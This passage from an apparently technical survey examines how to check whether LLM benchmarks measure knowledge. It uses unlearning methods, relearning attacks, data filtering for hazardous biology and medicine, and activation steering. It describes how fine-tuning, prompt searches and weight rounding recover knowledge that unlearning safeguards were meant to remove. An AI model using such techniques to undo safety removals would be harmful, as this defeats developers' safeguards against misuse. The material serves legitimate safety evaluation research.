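where μ is the variance of v in each direction and Tr(H) adds up how sharply the loss curves. The displacement averages to zero, so it has no first-order effect. If the loss curves upwards around z, as they assume, random noise makes the text less likely on average. The argument covers only small displacements, and RMU's may be large. They conclude that these methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In their experiments, a single word from the forget set could disrupt a model's answer to a question about something else.

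In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction u with one that separates true answers from false ones. In Zephyr-7B this lowered the WMDP score from 54.4 to 28.2 percent, about as much as a random direction did (25.6). But accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 39.0 to 44.9 percent, while the random direction left it at 38.4. They derived the direction from TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. Even so, a discriminant prediction about truthfulness could fail or succeed because of the choice of direction, which has nothing to do with biology.

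### Multiple choice and written answers

The written-answer test that separated Fan and colleagues' RMU and NPO models also separated the methods that train a model to refuse. The share of answers that included the correct answer fell from 70 percent to 38 percent for ELM, which trains a model to answer as it would if prompted to be a novice. It fell to 24 percent for DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to its old answer, and to 7 percent for IDK+AP, a stricter refusal method. Three automatic judges gave broadly the same pattern.

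Refusal methods look weak on multiple choice, probably because the model has to pick one of four letters and cannot decline. In written answers, DPO also left the model about as good at arithmetic and following instructions as before. A researcher who used only multiple choice would have missed both the suppression of the targeted knowledge and the limited damage to other abilities.

Zhili Feng and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that even the direction of the effect can depend on the format. They searched for short additions to the prompt that would make a model answer WMDP questions correctly, and counted how often the search succeeded for Zephyr-7B and for copies unlearned with RMU and NPO.

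| What counted as the right answer | RMU copy | NPO copy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter beats the other three letters | Slightly fewer successes than the original | Slightly fewer |
| The correct letter beats every other possible token | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes out the correct answer | Fewer | More than the original |

NPO therefore looked like a modest success, a large success or a step backwards. Fan and colleagues' NPO model almost never wrote a correct answer, but they used ordinary prompts and a different model.

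### The logic of a recovery test

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a stricter test in 2024, called retraining on T. One of their datasets, Years, consists of 20th-century events and their dates. For 1,000 such facts the procedure would be:

1. Split the facts into 800 for retraining (T) and 200 for testing (V), with as little overlap in information as possible.
2. Unlearn all 1,000.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the 800.
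4. Ask about the 200.

You usually can't infer the year of one event from the year of another. If the 200 dates return, the model must still have contained them, because the retraining cannot have taught them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of more than 88 percent. This was strong evidence that leading unlearning methods had mainly changed whether the models expressed the knowledge.

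Around the same time, Jakub Łucki and colleagues got similar results by retraining on material the model was supposed to keep. In Feng and colleagues' account of this work, an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent after fine-tuning on a tiny amount of such material. The original model scored 64.4 percent.

In some newer tests, researchers retrain the model on the forget set and then ask it about the same facts. Because the retraining supplies the answers, a rise in accuracy is unsurprising, and only its speed helps show whether the model retained the knowledge. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory this way in the 1880s, measuring how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it originally. To make the same comparison for a model, a researcher has to know how fast a model with no memory of the material learns it.

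*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides that comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained the answers. The paper's own method slowed this down but still fell short of a model retrained without the invented authors. *BLADE* (2026) applies a similar test to its own method and a rival, and the unlearning weakens in both. Before this test, an AI judge had found almost no trace of the forgotten authors in BLADE's answers on one TOFU split, so answers that seemed clean did not guarantee that the unlearning would last.

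### Making knowledge harder to recover

Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why retraining works so well. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and retraining on part of the forget set often reverses more than 90 percent of the change there. Under a simplified model of training, they derive

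recovered fraction ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose some amount of retraining makes cσ²T equal to 3 in a common direction. It will undo 95 percent of the change there, but only about 3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), removes the common directions from the calculation of the forget term, so that training acts on the others. They combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes common directions from the weight updates. They used a second basic method, MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a model's multilayer perceptrons away from their original directions.

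The table shows results on Years for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 68.4 percent on Years and 65.1 percent on MMLU before unlearning. The recovered share is the rise in score after retraining divided by the fall from unlearning. The chance level cancels out of this ratio.

| Method | Years after unlearning | Years after retraining | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% | 56.8% |
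| RMU + MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 64% | 52.0% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 18% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 5% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 59% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement on Years comes from CIR, and MCU adds to it. The model in the last row is the most useful for validation because it lost most of the dates but only 1.3 points of general knowledge. The RMU models lost about 8 points or more on MMLU, so a drop in their scores on another benchmark would be hard to attribute to the missing dates.

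To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also removed the same number of medium-variance or random directions. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, scores after retraining were 31.6 percent with the common directions removed, 36.9 with the medium-variance ones removed and 37.6 with random ones removed. The gains during retraining differed much more, at 5.7, 17.4 and 17.7 points respectively. But the two comparison models started at about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so part of their gain was probably a return to chance level.

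In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect instead that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on a few facts from the set would then switch off the inhibitor and bring back the rest of the set. They therefore unlearn in stages. They split the forget set at random into parts A, B and C, then unlearn A while retaining B and C, then A and B while retaining C, and finally all three. This should create several inhibitors, some of which stay in place when retraining switches off the others.

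In Zephyr-7B, the layered version of RMU protected A after retraining on C, but did not protect C after retraining on A. Retraining used multiple-choice questions from one part of WMDP, and testing used the other parts. After retraining on C, accuracy on A was 43 percent with ordinary RMU and 26 percent with the layered version. After retraining on A, accuracy on C was 45 percent with ordinary RMU and 50 percent with the layered version. These figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in the retraining, which biases them upwards. In one comparison, changing the format of the retraining material moved the result by 13 points.

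Recovery is not always complete even without such defences. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes between 10 and 50 percent of a body of knowledge to make a model that people can practise teaching. Retraining always helped but never restored the model's original accuracy, and the gap grew with the amount unlearned.

### When the test supplies the answers

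Unless retraining could not have supplied the knowledge, recovery on held-out questions does not show that the knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues tested whether retraining could supply it, using Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known TOFU's invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

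They attribute the rise to spurious correlations, meaning patterns shared by the questions that help a model pick the right option without knowing the author. They treat the questions as being about different people. Because there are ten questions per author, this is only safe if the researcher splits the data by author. Otherwise, a model could learn facts about an author from one question and use them to answer another.

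A toy experiment by Qian and colleagues has the same weakness. They trained a simple classifier to recognise clusters of points on a plane, made it unlearn clusters A and B, and retrained it on B. Accuracy on A returned to 93 percent, but it recovered more when the clusters were interspersed than when they were well separated. We would also expect this if training on B taught the classifier about nearby points, whether or not it had stored anything about A.

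Retraining results also depend on format. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material with NPO, using multiple-choice questions, and with RMU, using running text. They then retrained each model on both kinds of material. Knowledge returned at considerably different speeds across the four combinations, even where the material covered the same information. A researcher who doesn't know how a model was unlearned may therefore choose a weak test and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly attributes recovery after retraining on harmless text to shared syntax.

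Prompts can supply information as well. Some evaluators leave the weights alone and run an automatic search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Łucki and colleagues' string was 100 tokens long and brought accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55 percent. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

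100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Spelling out the correct letters for 55 percent of the questions takes

1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 = 1,430 bits.

So the string could in principle contain all the answers it appeared to draw out. It would need even less room than calculated, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. But the calculation only shows that the answers would fit. The search used just a few of the questions, so it would have had to get the remaining answers from a model.

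Feng and colleagues then overfitted a small Llama model to the test, used that model to search for a string, and put the string before the questions they gave to the ordinary version. The ordinary version's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although it had not unlearned anything. They take this as evidence that the search can inject knowledge, but the string may just have changed how the model picks answer letters. In their tests of an unlearned model, a string that produced 53.9 percent accuracy when they scored its choice of letter produced only 26.3 percent when they judged its written answers.

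They propose two principles:

- **Minimal information injection.** A test should add as little information as possible to the model it examines. Evaluators should measure what their prompts and retraining add, and work within a fixed budget.
- **Downstream task awareness.** A test should cover the ways in which people will use the model. Evaluators should report results for several formats, including written answers.

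They also recommend tests of memorisation as a high bar. One such test divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a short prompt still produces a long passage from the forget set, the unlearning has failed; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### How much of the recovery evidence survives

Feng and colleagues' criticism is most damaging for recovery on TOFU, for prompts found by automatic search, and for results that rest only on answer letters. It is less damaging for the experiments with Years, because every row of Xiao and colleagues' table comes from the same retraining procedure on the same events. If that retraining had taught the missing dates, or a trick for guessing them, all the models should have gained, but RMU's model gained 31 points and the most resistant one gained 2. The same argument applies to layered unlearning.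 Both models were retrained on part C, yet accuracy on part A was 17 points higher in the ordinary one.

However, a model might appear to resist recovery because unlearning made it worse at learning anything. Testing whether each model learned the facts used for retraining would help rule this out.

Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can also weaken unlearning. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on school arithmetic, classifying the sentiment of short texts, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks can hardly have taught the models biology, but the fine-tuning still weakened the unlearning on WMDP. The effect was smaller than that of retraining on the forget set. NPO and its relatives generally resisted retraining on the forget set better than RMU, but NPO did worse than RMU on multiple choice after unrelated fine-tuning.

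They also stored the weights with fewer digits, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. An NPO model that had unlearned MUSE's books scored 2.1 on questions about them at full precision and 30.3 after rounding. The rounding used no text, so the information must still have been in the weights. Rounding probably erased the small weight changes that had suppressed it. The effect did not appear on WMDP, where NPO's accuracy stayed at 28 percent.

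 Much of the recovery reported for facts from a model's original training is therefore probably real, though the exact percentages are unreliable.

A model that never learned the facts makes the best control. In the invented results below, the unlearned model and the control both score 30 percent on the held-out dates before receiving the same retraining.

| Unlearned model after retraining | Never-taught model after retraining | Most likely explanation |
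|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | The dates were still stored, and unlearning had suppressed them |
| 60% | 58% | The retraining supplied the answers or a way of guessing them |
| 32% | 31% | No sign of stored dates, if the unlearned model can still learn |
| 32% | 58% | Unlearning damaged the model's ability to learn from the retraining |

### Stored knowledge and accessible knowledge

Suppose a benchmark consists of questions about historical dates. RMU lowers a model's score from 68 to 33 percent, and retraining on other dates brings it back to 64. The score of 33 was a good measure of the model's accessible knowledge, which is information it can use when someone asks for it in an ordinary way. It was a poor measure of the model's stored knowledge, which is information in the weights that a small change could bring out. Whether the benchmark measured the model's knowledge correctly depends on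 which kind its makers meant.

The case for measuring accessible knowledge is that most people use benchmarks to choose models, and a student choosing a history tutor gains nothing from dates that the model contains but can't produce. Exams for people also give no mark to a candidate who can't recall a date, even if a hint would have brought it back. Accessibility also varies in unmodified models. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models on facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Before any unlearning, the models more often recalled facts that were more entangled with the rest of their knowledge, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. An ordinary score may therefore partly reflect how well connected a fact is, as well as whether the model has encountered it.

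This reading makes the benchmark impossible to fault if accessible knowledge just means whatever the model shows on the test, because every score is then correct by definition. The makers need to say in what form the knowledge should be accessible, and check it with other questions. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the same model with the same prompt did about twice as well when it chose a lettered answer as when it wrote one out, so a claim about "accessible" knowledge is ambiguous unless it states the format.

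Stored knowledge matters more when other people can change the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, perhaps for an unrelated purpose, and bring back what a developer thought it had removed. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would get false reassurance from a low score. The ordinary meaning of "knowledge" also somewhat favours counting what is stored, since we would normally say that a model which recovers hundreds of dates after training on different ones had known them all along.

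Enough retraining will put any fact into a model, so relearning a fact doesn't by itself show that the model still had it stored. A test therefore has to fix how much retraining counts as a small change and compare the results with those of a model that never learned the material.

 

Researchers can't make that comparison by running a benchmark once on an unchanged model, so they need to include retraining when they test a claim about stored knowledge.

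The choice between accessible and stored knowledge also determines which interventions can validate a benchmark. If the makers claim to measure accessible knowledge, RMU is a reasonable way to change the attribute, provided that written answers confirm the loss and the model can still answer other questions. If they claim to measure stored knowledge, a method has hardly changed the attribute when retraining undoes its effect. The fall from 68 to 33 percent would then show that the score responds to what the model expresses, but not whether it responds to what the model has stored. That wouldn't make the benchmark invalid under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition, but a low score would be weak evidence of ignorance.

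Testing the claim about stored knowledge requires an intervention whose effect lasts through a recovery test, such as MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU on Years. Lasting through one test with a limited amount of retraining still doesn't prove that the dates are gone. According to Xiao and colleagues' formula, changes in the rarer directions are slow to reverse, so longer or better-chosen retraining might still recover some of the information.

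## Training models without the relevant data

In data ablation, a researcher leaves a subject such as biology out of the training text, trains a model from scratch and compares it with a model trained on all the text. This fixes the attribute more firmly than unlearning does, because the model's knowledge of biology depends only on the text the researcher chose, and retraining cannot bring back knowledge the model never had. Data ablation also avoids teaching the model to refuse biology questions or pushing its activations in a random direction, two common causes of a misleading drop in score.

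The comparison is less exact in another respect, because two models trained separately on different text differ in every weight, whereas two copies of one model differ only in what the researcher altered. The separately trained models would differ somewhat even if the text were the same, because training starts from random numbers. A gap of a point or two between their scores may therefore have nothing to do with the missing biology text.

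Training is also expensive. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and they paid for the runs from a computing contract worth $476,000. Finding the documents to remove added less than 1 percent to the computation.

### Choices to make before training

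The researcher has to settle several things in advance, since changing any of them later means training again.

- **What to filter.** A narrow filter leaves some of the subject in the text. A broad one also removes material on neighbouring subjects, and scores on those may then fall too.
- **What to put in its place.** Removing biology papers leaves a text with less science in it. In one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed from the last stage of training with others that used similar vocabulary but that a classifier had judged harmless.
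- **How to match the total training.** A model trained on less text tends to be worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues gave every model 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through their smaller collections slightly more than once.
- **How many models to train.** One filtered and one unfiltered model are the minimum. Several runs of each would show how much scores vary by chance, and a model trained without a random sample of documents would show what losing that much text does by itself.

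The unfiltered model must also have learned the subject, or there is no knowledge for filtering to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that even their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a collection of educational web pages.

### Guessable answers in WMDP-Bio

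O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They measured this with the 1,273 four-option questions in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Their experiment also turned out to test the benchmark.

A rule that always picks the longest option gets 46 percent of the questions right and requires no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent, and it finished at 52.79 percent, about 7 points above that rule. They made two smaller sets of questions to reduce this problem.

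For the first, they showed three other models the answer options without the questions. The models still answered 54.67, 51.38 and 50.12 percent correctly. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues set these aside as shortcut questions and called the remaining 868 the Robust set. By subtraction, the three models were right on about 34, 29 and 27 percent of the Robust questions, which is fairly close to chance.

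For the second set, Verified Cloze, the researchers removed the options from the prompt, so the model cannot compare them. It reads only the question, and they calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. The researchers used a language model to identify 197 of these and removed them, which left 1,076.

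The name "shortcut" may be too strong. If only one of four options is a true statement, a model that knows biology can spot it without seeing the question, so the 405 questions probably include some that the three models answered from knowledge of biology.

### What filtering did to the scores

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had collected on the relevant topics. A language model extracted specialist terms from about 15,000 of them, and a second check cut the list to 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

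The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which removed 4.96 percent of the total.

The last column of the table gives the chance-corrected drop for the strong filter.

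| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Drop (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 0.46 |
| Shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 0.50 |
| Robust set | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 0.47 |
| Verified Cloze set | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% | 1.05 |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% | 0.09 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% | 0.03 |
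| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% | 0.00 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% | 0.00 |

The strong filter's figure for the Robust set is slightly uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 35.37 percent, which fits the score for all questions better.

Scores on the general tests mostly changed little, as a discriminant prediction would require. The exception is LAMBADA, where the weakly filtered model gained 7 points. That gain may mean little, because the paper gives two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.08 and 51.87 percent.

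WMDP-Bio measures, at least in part, the knowledge its makers intended it to measure. Removing documents on the subject from the training data lowered the model's score by 12.88 points and hardly affected its scores on the other tests. But the strongly filtered model still scored 14.9 points above chance (25 percent), more than half of the unfiltered model's 27.8-point margin.

The surviving margin could come from clues in the options or from biology that the filter missed. The Cloze result favours clues, because the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing once the options were removed from the prompt. If that means nearly all the tested knowledge was gone, the know-or-guess assumption predicts a drop of about 1 on the full benchmark, but the actual drop was 0.46. However, Cloze questions are hard for every model, so a filtered model with some knowledge left could easily score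 at chance on them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model, scored 72.43 percent on the full benchmark and 46.28 percent on the Cloze set.

The strong filter halved the model's margin over chance on the shortcut questions, much as it did on the Robust set. Knowledge of biology evidently helps even with the questions that are easiest to guess, which is further evidence against a simple division between clues and knowledge.

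### A floor above chance

If a model that has never studied the subject gets about 40 percent, then 25 percent is the wrong floor for WMDP-Bio. With a floor f, the fraction of answers a model knows is

k = (score − f) / (1 − f).

For the unfiltered model, k is 37 percent if the floor is 25 percent, and 21 percent if the floor is 39.91 percent. The 21 percent figure is only an estimate. A filtered model may retain some relevant knowledge, which would make the floor too high. A stronger model may be better at exploiting clues and so have a higher floor.

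The higher floor also changes how we should read some unlearning results. Fan and colleagues' RMU and NPO copies of Llama-3-8B scored 27 and 28 percent on WMDP. A model that only lacked the knowledge should have scored considerably higher by using the clues. Unlearning therefore seems to have also damaged the models' ability to compare options, or taught them to avoid the right ones. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but a score near 25 percent on a benchmark with guessable answers is a reason to suspect that unlearning did more than remove knowledge.

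The choice of question set affects comparisons between models too. Gemma-3 4B scored 8 points higher than the unfiltered model on the full benchmark but almost exactly the same on the Cloze set. Tulu-3 8B scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the full benchmark (69.60 to 72.43 percent) but higher on the Cloze set (49.81 to 46.28 percent).

### Ruling out other causes of the drop

The filter might have removed multiple-choice biology exercises, which would have given the filtered models less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the Robust set, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points.

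A harder problem is that WMDP's makers wrote questions using some of the same papers that supplied the filter's word list. The filter was therefore especially likely to remove documents that the test covers. The drop in score shows that the score depends on material close to the questions, but it is weaker evidence that the score tracks knowledge of the whole subject. A virology exam written by people who had never seen those papers would be a better manipulation check.

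### Supplying a passage and supplying false ones

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write another 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection. They asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

We would expect this if filtering had removed stored facts and left other abilities alone. The filtered models could still read technical biology, find the relevant statement and choose the matching letter. Models treated with circuit breaking, a form of training that redirects a model's activations on unwanted material, often failed even when the text they were given contained the answer. Missing facts alone therefore don't explain their low scores.

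The result also limits what a developer can conclude from a low WMDP-Bio score. The benchmark comes closer to measuring what a model can recall than what it can do with a search tool, which may matter more to a developer worried about misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to lower the scores further with false information. They had a language model rewrite the papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with most of the content replaced by loosely related statements about the parts of a cell. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

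They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the answer options. If so, part of a WMDP-Bio score reflects familiarity with how biologists write. But the filtered models may also have learned some correct biology from the documents, which were not wholly false. For the first version, the language model was told to leave common knowledge alone and change only material at college level or above.

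In a second case, scores rose without the models gaining any new facts. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a fixed change to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the test questions. This worked surprisingly well for filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on the Cloze questions. They think the change may have triggered general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions.

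### Further training

To see how long the effect of filtering lasted, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the papers themselves for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, well beyond other researchers' recovery tests on unlearned models. They report that the filtered models gained knowledge more than ten times more slowly than models with post-training safeguards such as circuit breaking.

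Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gives a cleaner comparison because the articles contain almost none of the answers. The filtered models' scores stayed the same. The effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, so the models treated with it had probably kept much of the knowledge.

The drop after filtering lasted through ordinary further training, so it is better evidence that a score depends on stored knowledge than a drop after RMU or circuit breaking is.

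### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology, a related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared two ways of filtering the data. Document filtering discards a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering keeps the page but either hides the medical words and phrases from the model or leaves them in the input without training the model to predict them.

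The largest filtered models scored around chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which resembles the United States licensing exam. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on MMLU's medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions and did not change scores on its subjects outside medicine and biology. A language model judged the token-filtered models' open-ended answers to common health questions to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

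This experiment is better designed for validation than the WMDP-Bio one in one way, because Rathi and Radford defined medicine without reference to any of the tests. Performance fell on two exams from different countries and on a written test, so a quirk of one benchmark probably doesn't explain the result. Scores fell to about chance, whereas filtered models stayed near 40 percent on WMDP-Bio. The medical exams may contain fewer clues, though Rathi and Radford's models were also much smaller and may have been worse at using them.

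Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the top pages until they had cut 20 percent of the tokens. During training, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical pages after every 50 ordinary steps. DETER models therefore see medical text and learn to predict it badly, which is different from only removing the data. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with filtering alone.

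Their models have 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, and at that size accuracy on a multiple-choice test can be close to chance regardless of what the model has learned. They therefore measured loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token of the correct answer. A higher loss means worse performance. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the largest models than for one trained on all the data. For the RMU model, they filtered the training data first and applied unlearning afterwards.

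| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other subjects | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

With natural logarithms, an increase of 1.27 means the typical probability of each token in a correct medical answer fell by a factor of about 3.6. The factor was about 1.6 for biology and 1.03 for other subjects. The scores moved in the predicted order, but biology moved enough that a researcher would have to decide beforehand whether a change of that size was acceptable. DETER separated medicine from biology more sharply.

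DETER models do not simply lack medical knowledge, however. On articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, filtering alone raised the loss by 0.21, and DETER raised it by 8.04. On average, the filtered model gave each token about four fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The DETER model gave it about one three-thousandth, far less than a model that had merely never seen medicine would. DETER may be useful as a safeguard, but the filtered model is better for studying how ignorance affects a benchmark.

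The final column shows how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model. With filtering alone, about 100,000 tokens were enough, which seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the effects of filtering last. But Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on medical questions at the point where the models caught up. For the filtered model with 521 million weights, the gap between its loss and the unfiltered model's had grown from 1.37 to 1.54. The model had learned to predict medical prose but was no better at answering medical questions. Anyone who used PubMed loss as the only manipulation check would have concluded that the medical knowledge was back.

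### Removing benchmark questions

Data ablation can also test how much leaked questions raised a particular score, by removing them from the training text. Schaeffer and colleagues instead added test questions to the training text to see how far this could raise a score.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses this approach to check whether leaked questions explain the gains from a method for choosing training documents. Models trained on the chosen documents had scored 4.13 points higher than models trained on a random selection of the same size, on a group of tests that includes HellaSwag and PIQA. The researchers deleted every training document that shared a run of 13 tokens with the benchmarks, 0.13 percent of the total, then chose documents again from the rest and trained new models with 1.34 billion weights. The advantage fell to 3.40 points.

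Leaked copies therefore account for less than a fifth of the gain, if any. Deleting the overlapping questions from the tests, without retraining, left the advantage almost unchanged at 4.16 points. Some of the fall after retraining may come from the new selection of documents or from chance differences between runs. The paper's conclusion that these results rule out contamination is too strong, because a search for identical runs of tokens misses most of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

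The effect of leaked questions probably also depends on when they appear in training. In *Gaperon*, the developers added benchmark data late in training, and it raised scores less than they had expected.

### What data ablation can miss

Filters miss some relevant documents and remove some irrelevant ones. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99 percent of the medical documents in a labelled test set, but only 45 percent of the documents it removed were medical. With the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, 15 percent of the medical documents would have stayed. O'Brien and colleagues' word list also tended to remove too much. It flagged 98 percent of the relevant documents in their tests, along with many others, and it removed articles about the economic effects of COVID-19. If a biology score falls after such filtering, the loss of harmless science may explain part of the fall.

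Models can also learn a subject from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, which reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less loss of ability in biology.

A model may also learn things from documents that don't contain them. Research on how individual training documents affect a model's output suggests that some documents improve a skill without mentioning the subject. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as the unfiltered model, though they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A capable model might also work out some missing facts from general biology and chemistry.

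The evidence on whether larger models fill in the gaps comes only from small models. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with the unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For their largest token-filtered model, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering also had a greater effect as models grew, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were filling in the gaps. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, which reason much better.

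Data ablation also suits some attributes better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get to comply by putting examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. If they are right, a researcher validating a benchmark of honesty or refusal cannot expect to remove the attribute by leaving out a set of documents.

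## Steering activations on truthfulness and refusal benchmarks

Researchers can push a trained model towards or away from a disposition such as honesty while it runs. In activation steering, they add a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations as it processes each token.

### How to build and add a steering vector

The usual recipe has five steps.

1. **Write pairs of contrasting prompts.** The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the attribute. For truthfulness, researchers often take a question and add a true answer to one copy and a false answer to the other.
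2. **Record the activations.** They run the model on every prompt and save its activations at one place, often the last token.
3. **Subtract the averages.** The steering vector is v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two kinds of prompt.
4. **Choose a place and a strength.** They try several layers and several strengths on questions they have set aside.
5. **Add the vector while the model runs.** At each token, h becomes h′ = h + αv, where α is the strength.

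Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (3, 1) on true answers and (1, 2) on false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector (2, −1). Adding α = 0.5 times this vector changes activations of (1.5, 2) to (2.5, 1.5).

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the vector to the output of a whole layer. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds vectors only to some attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. To choose the heads, ITI trains a simple classifier on each one to tell true answers from false ones. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most heads in Llama2 7B do little better than chance at this. A vector taken from those heads would be mostly noise, so ITI uses only the best ones. It scales each vector by how much that head's activations normally vary.

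If the true answers used to build the steering vector are longer or more cautious than the false ones, the vector will also include length and caution. *PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by leaving out the answers and contrasting prompts that encourage the attribute with prompts that don't. It also calculates the steering strength instead of searching for it, using the smallest α that brings the activation within a chosen angle of the vector. Suppose the activation has a component of 2 along the vector and 10 perpendicular to it, and the target cosine is 0.5. The component along the vector then has to reach 10 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.5²), or about 5.8, so the method adds 3.8.

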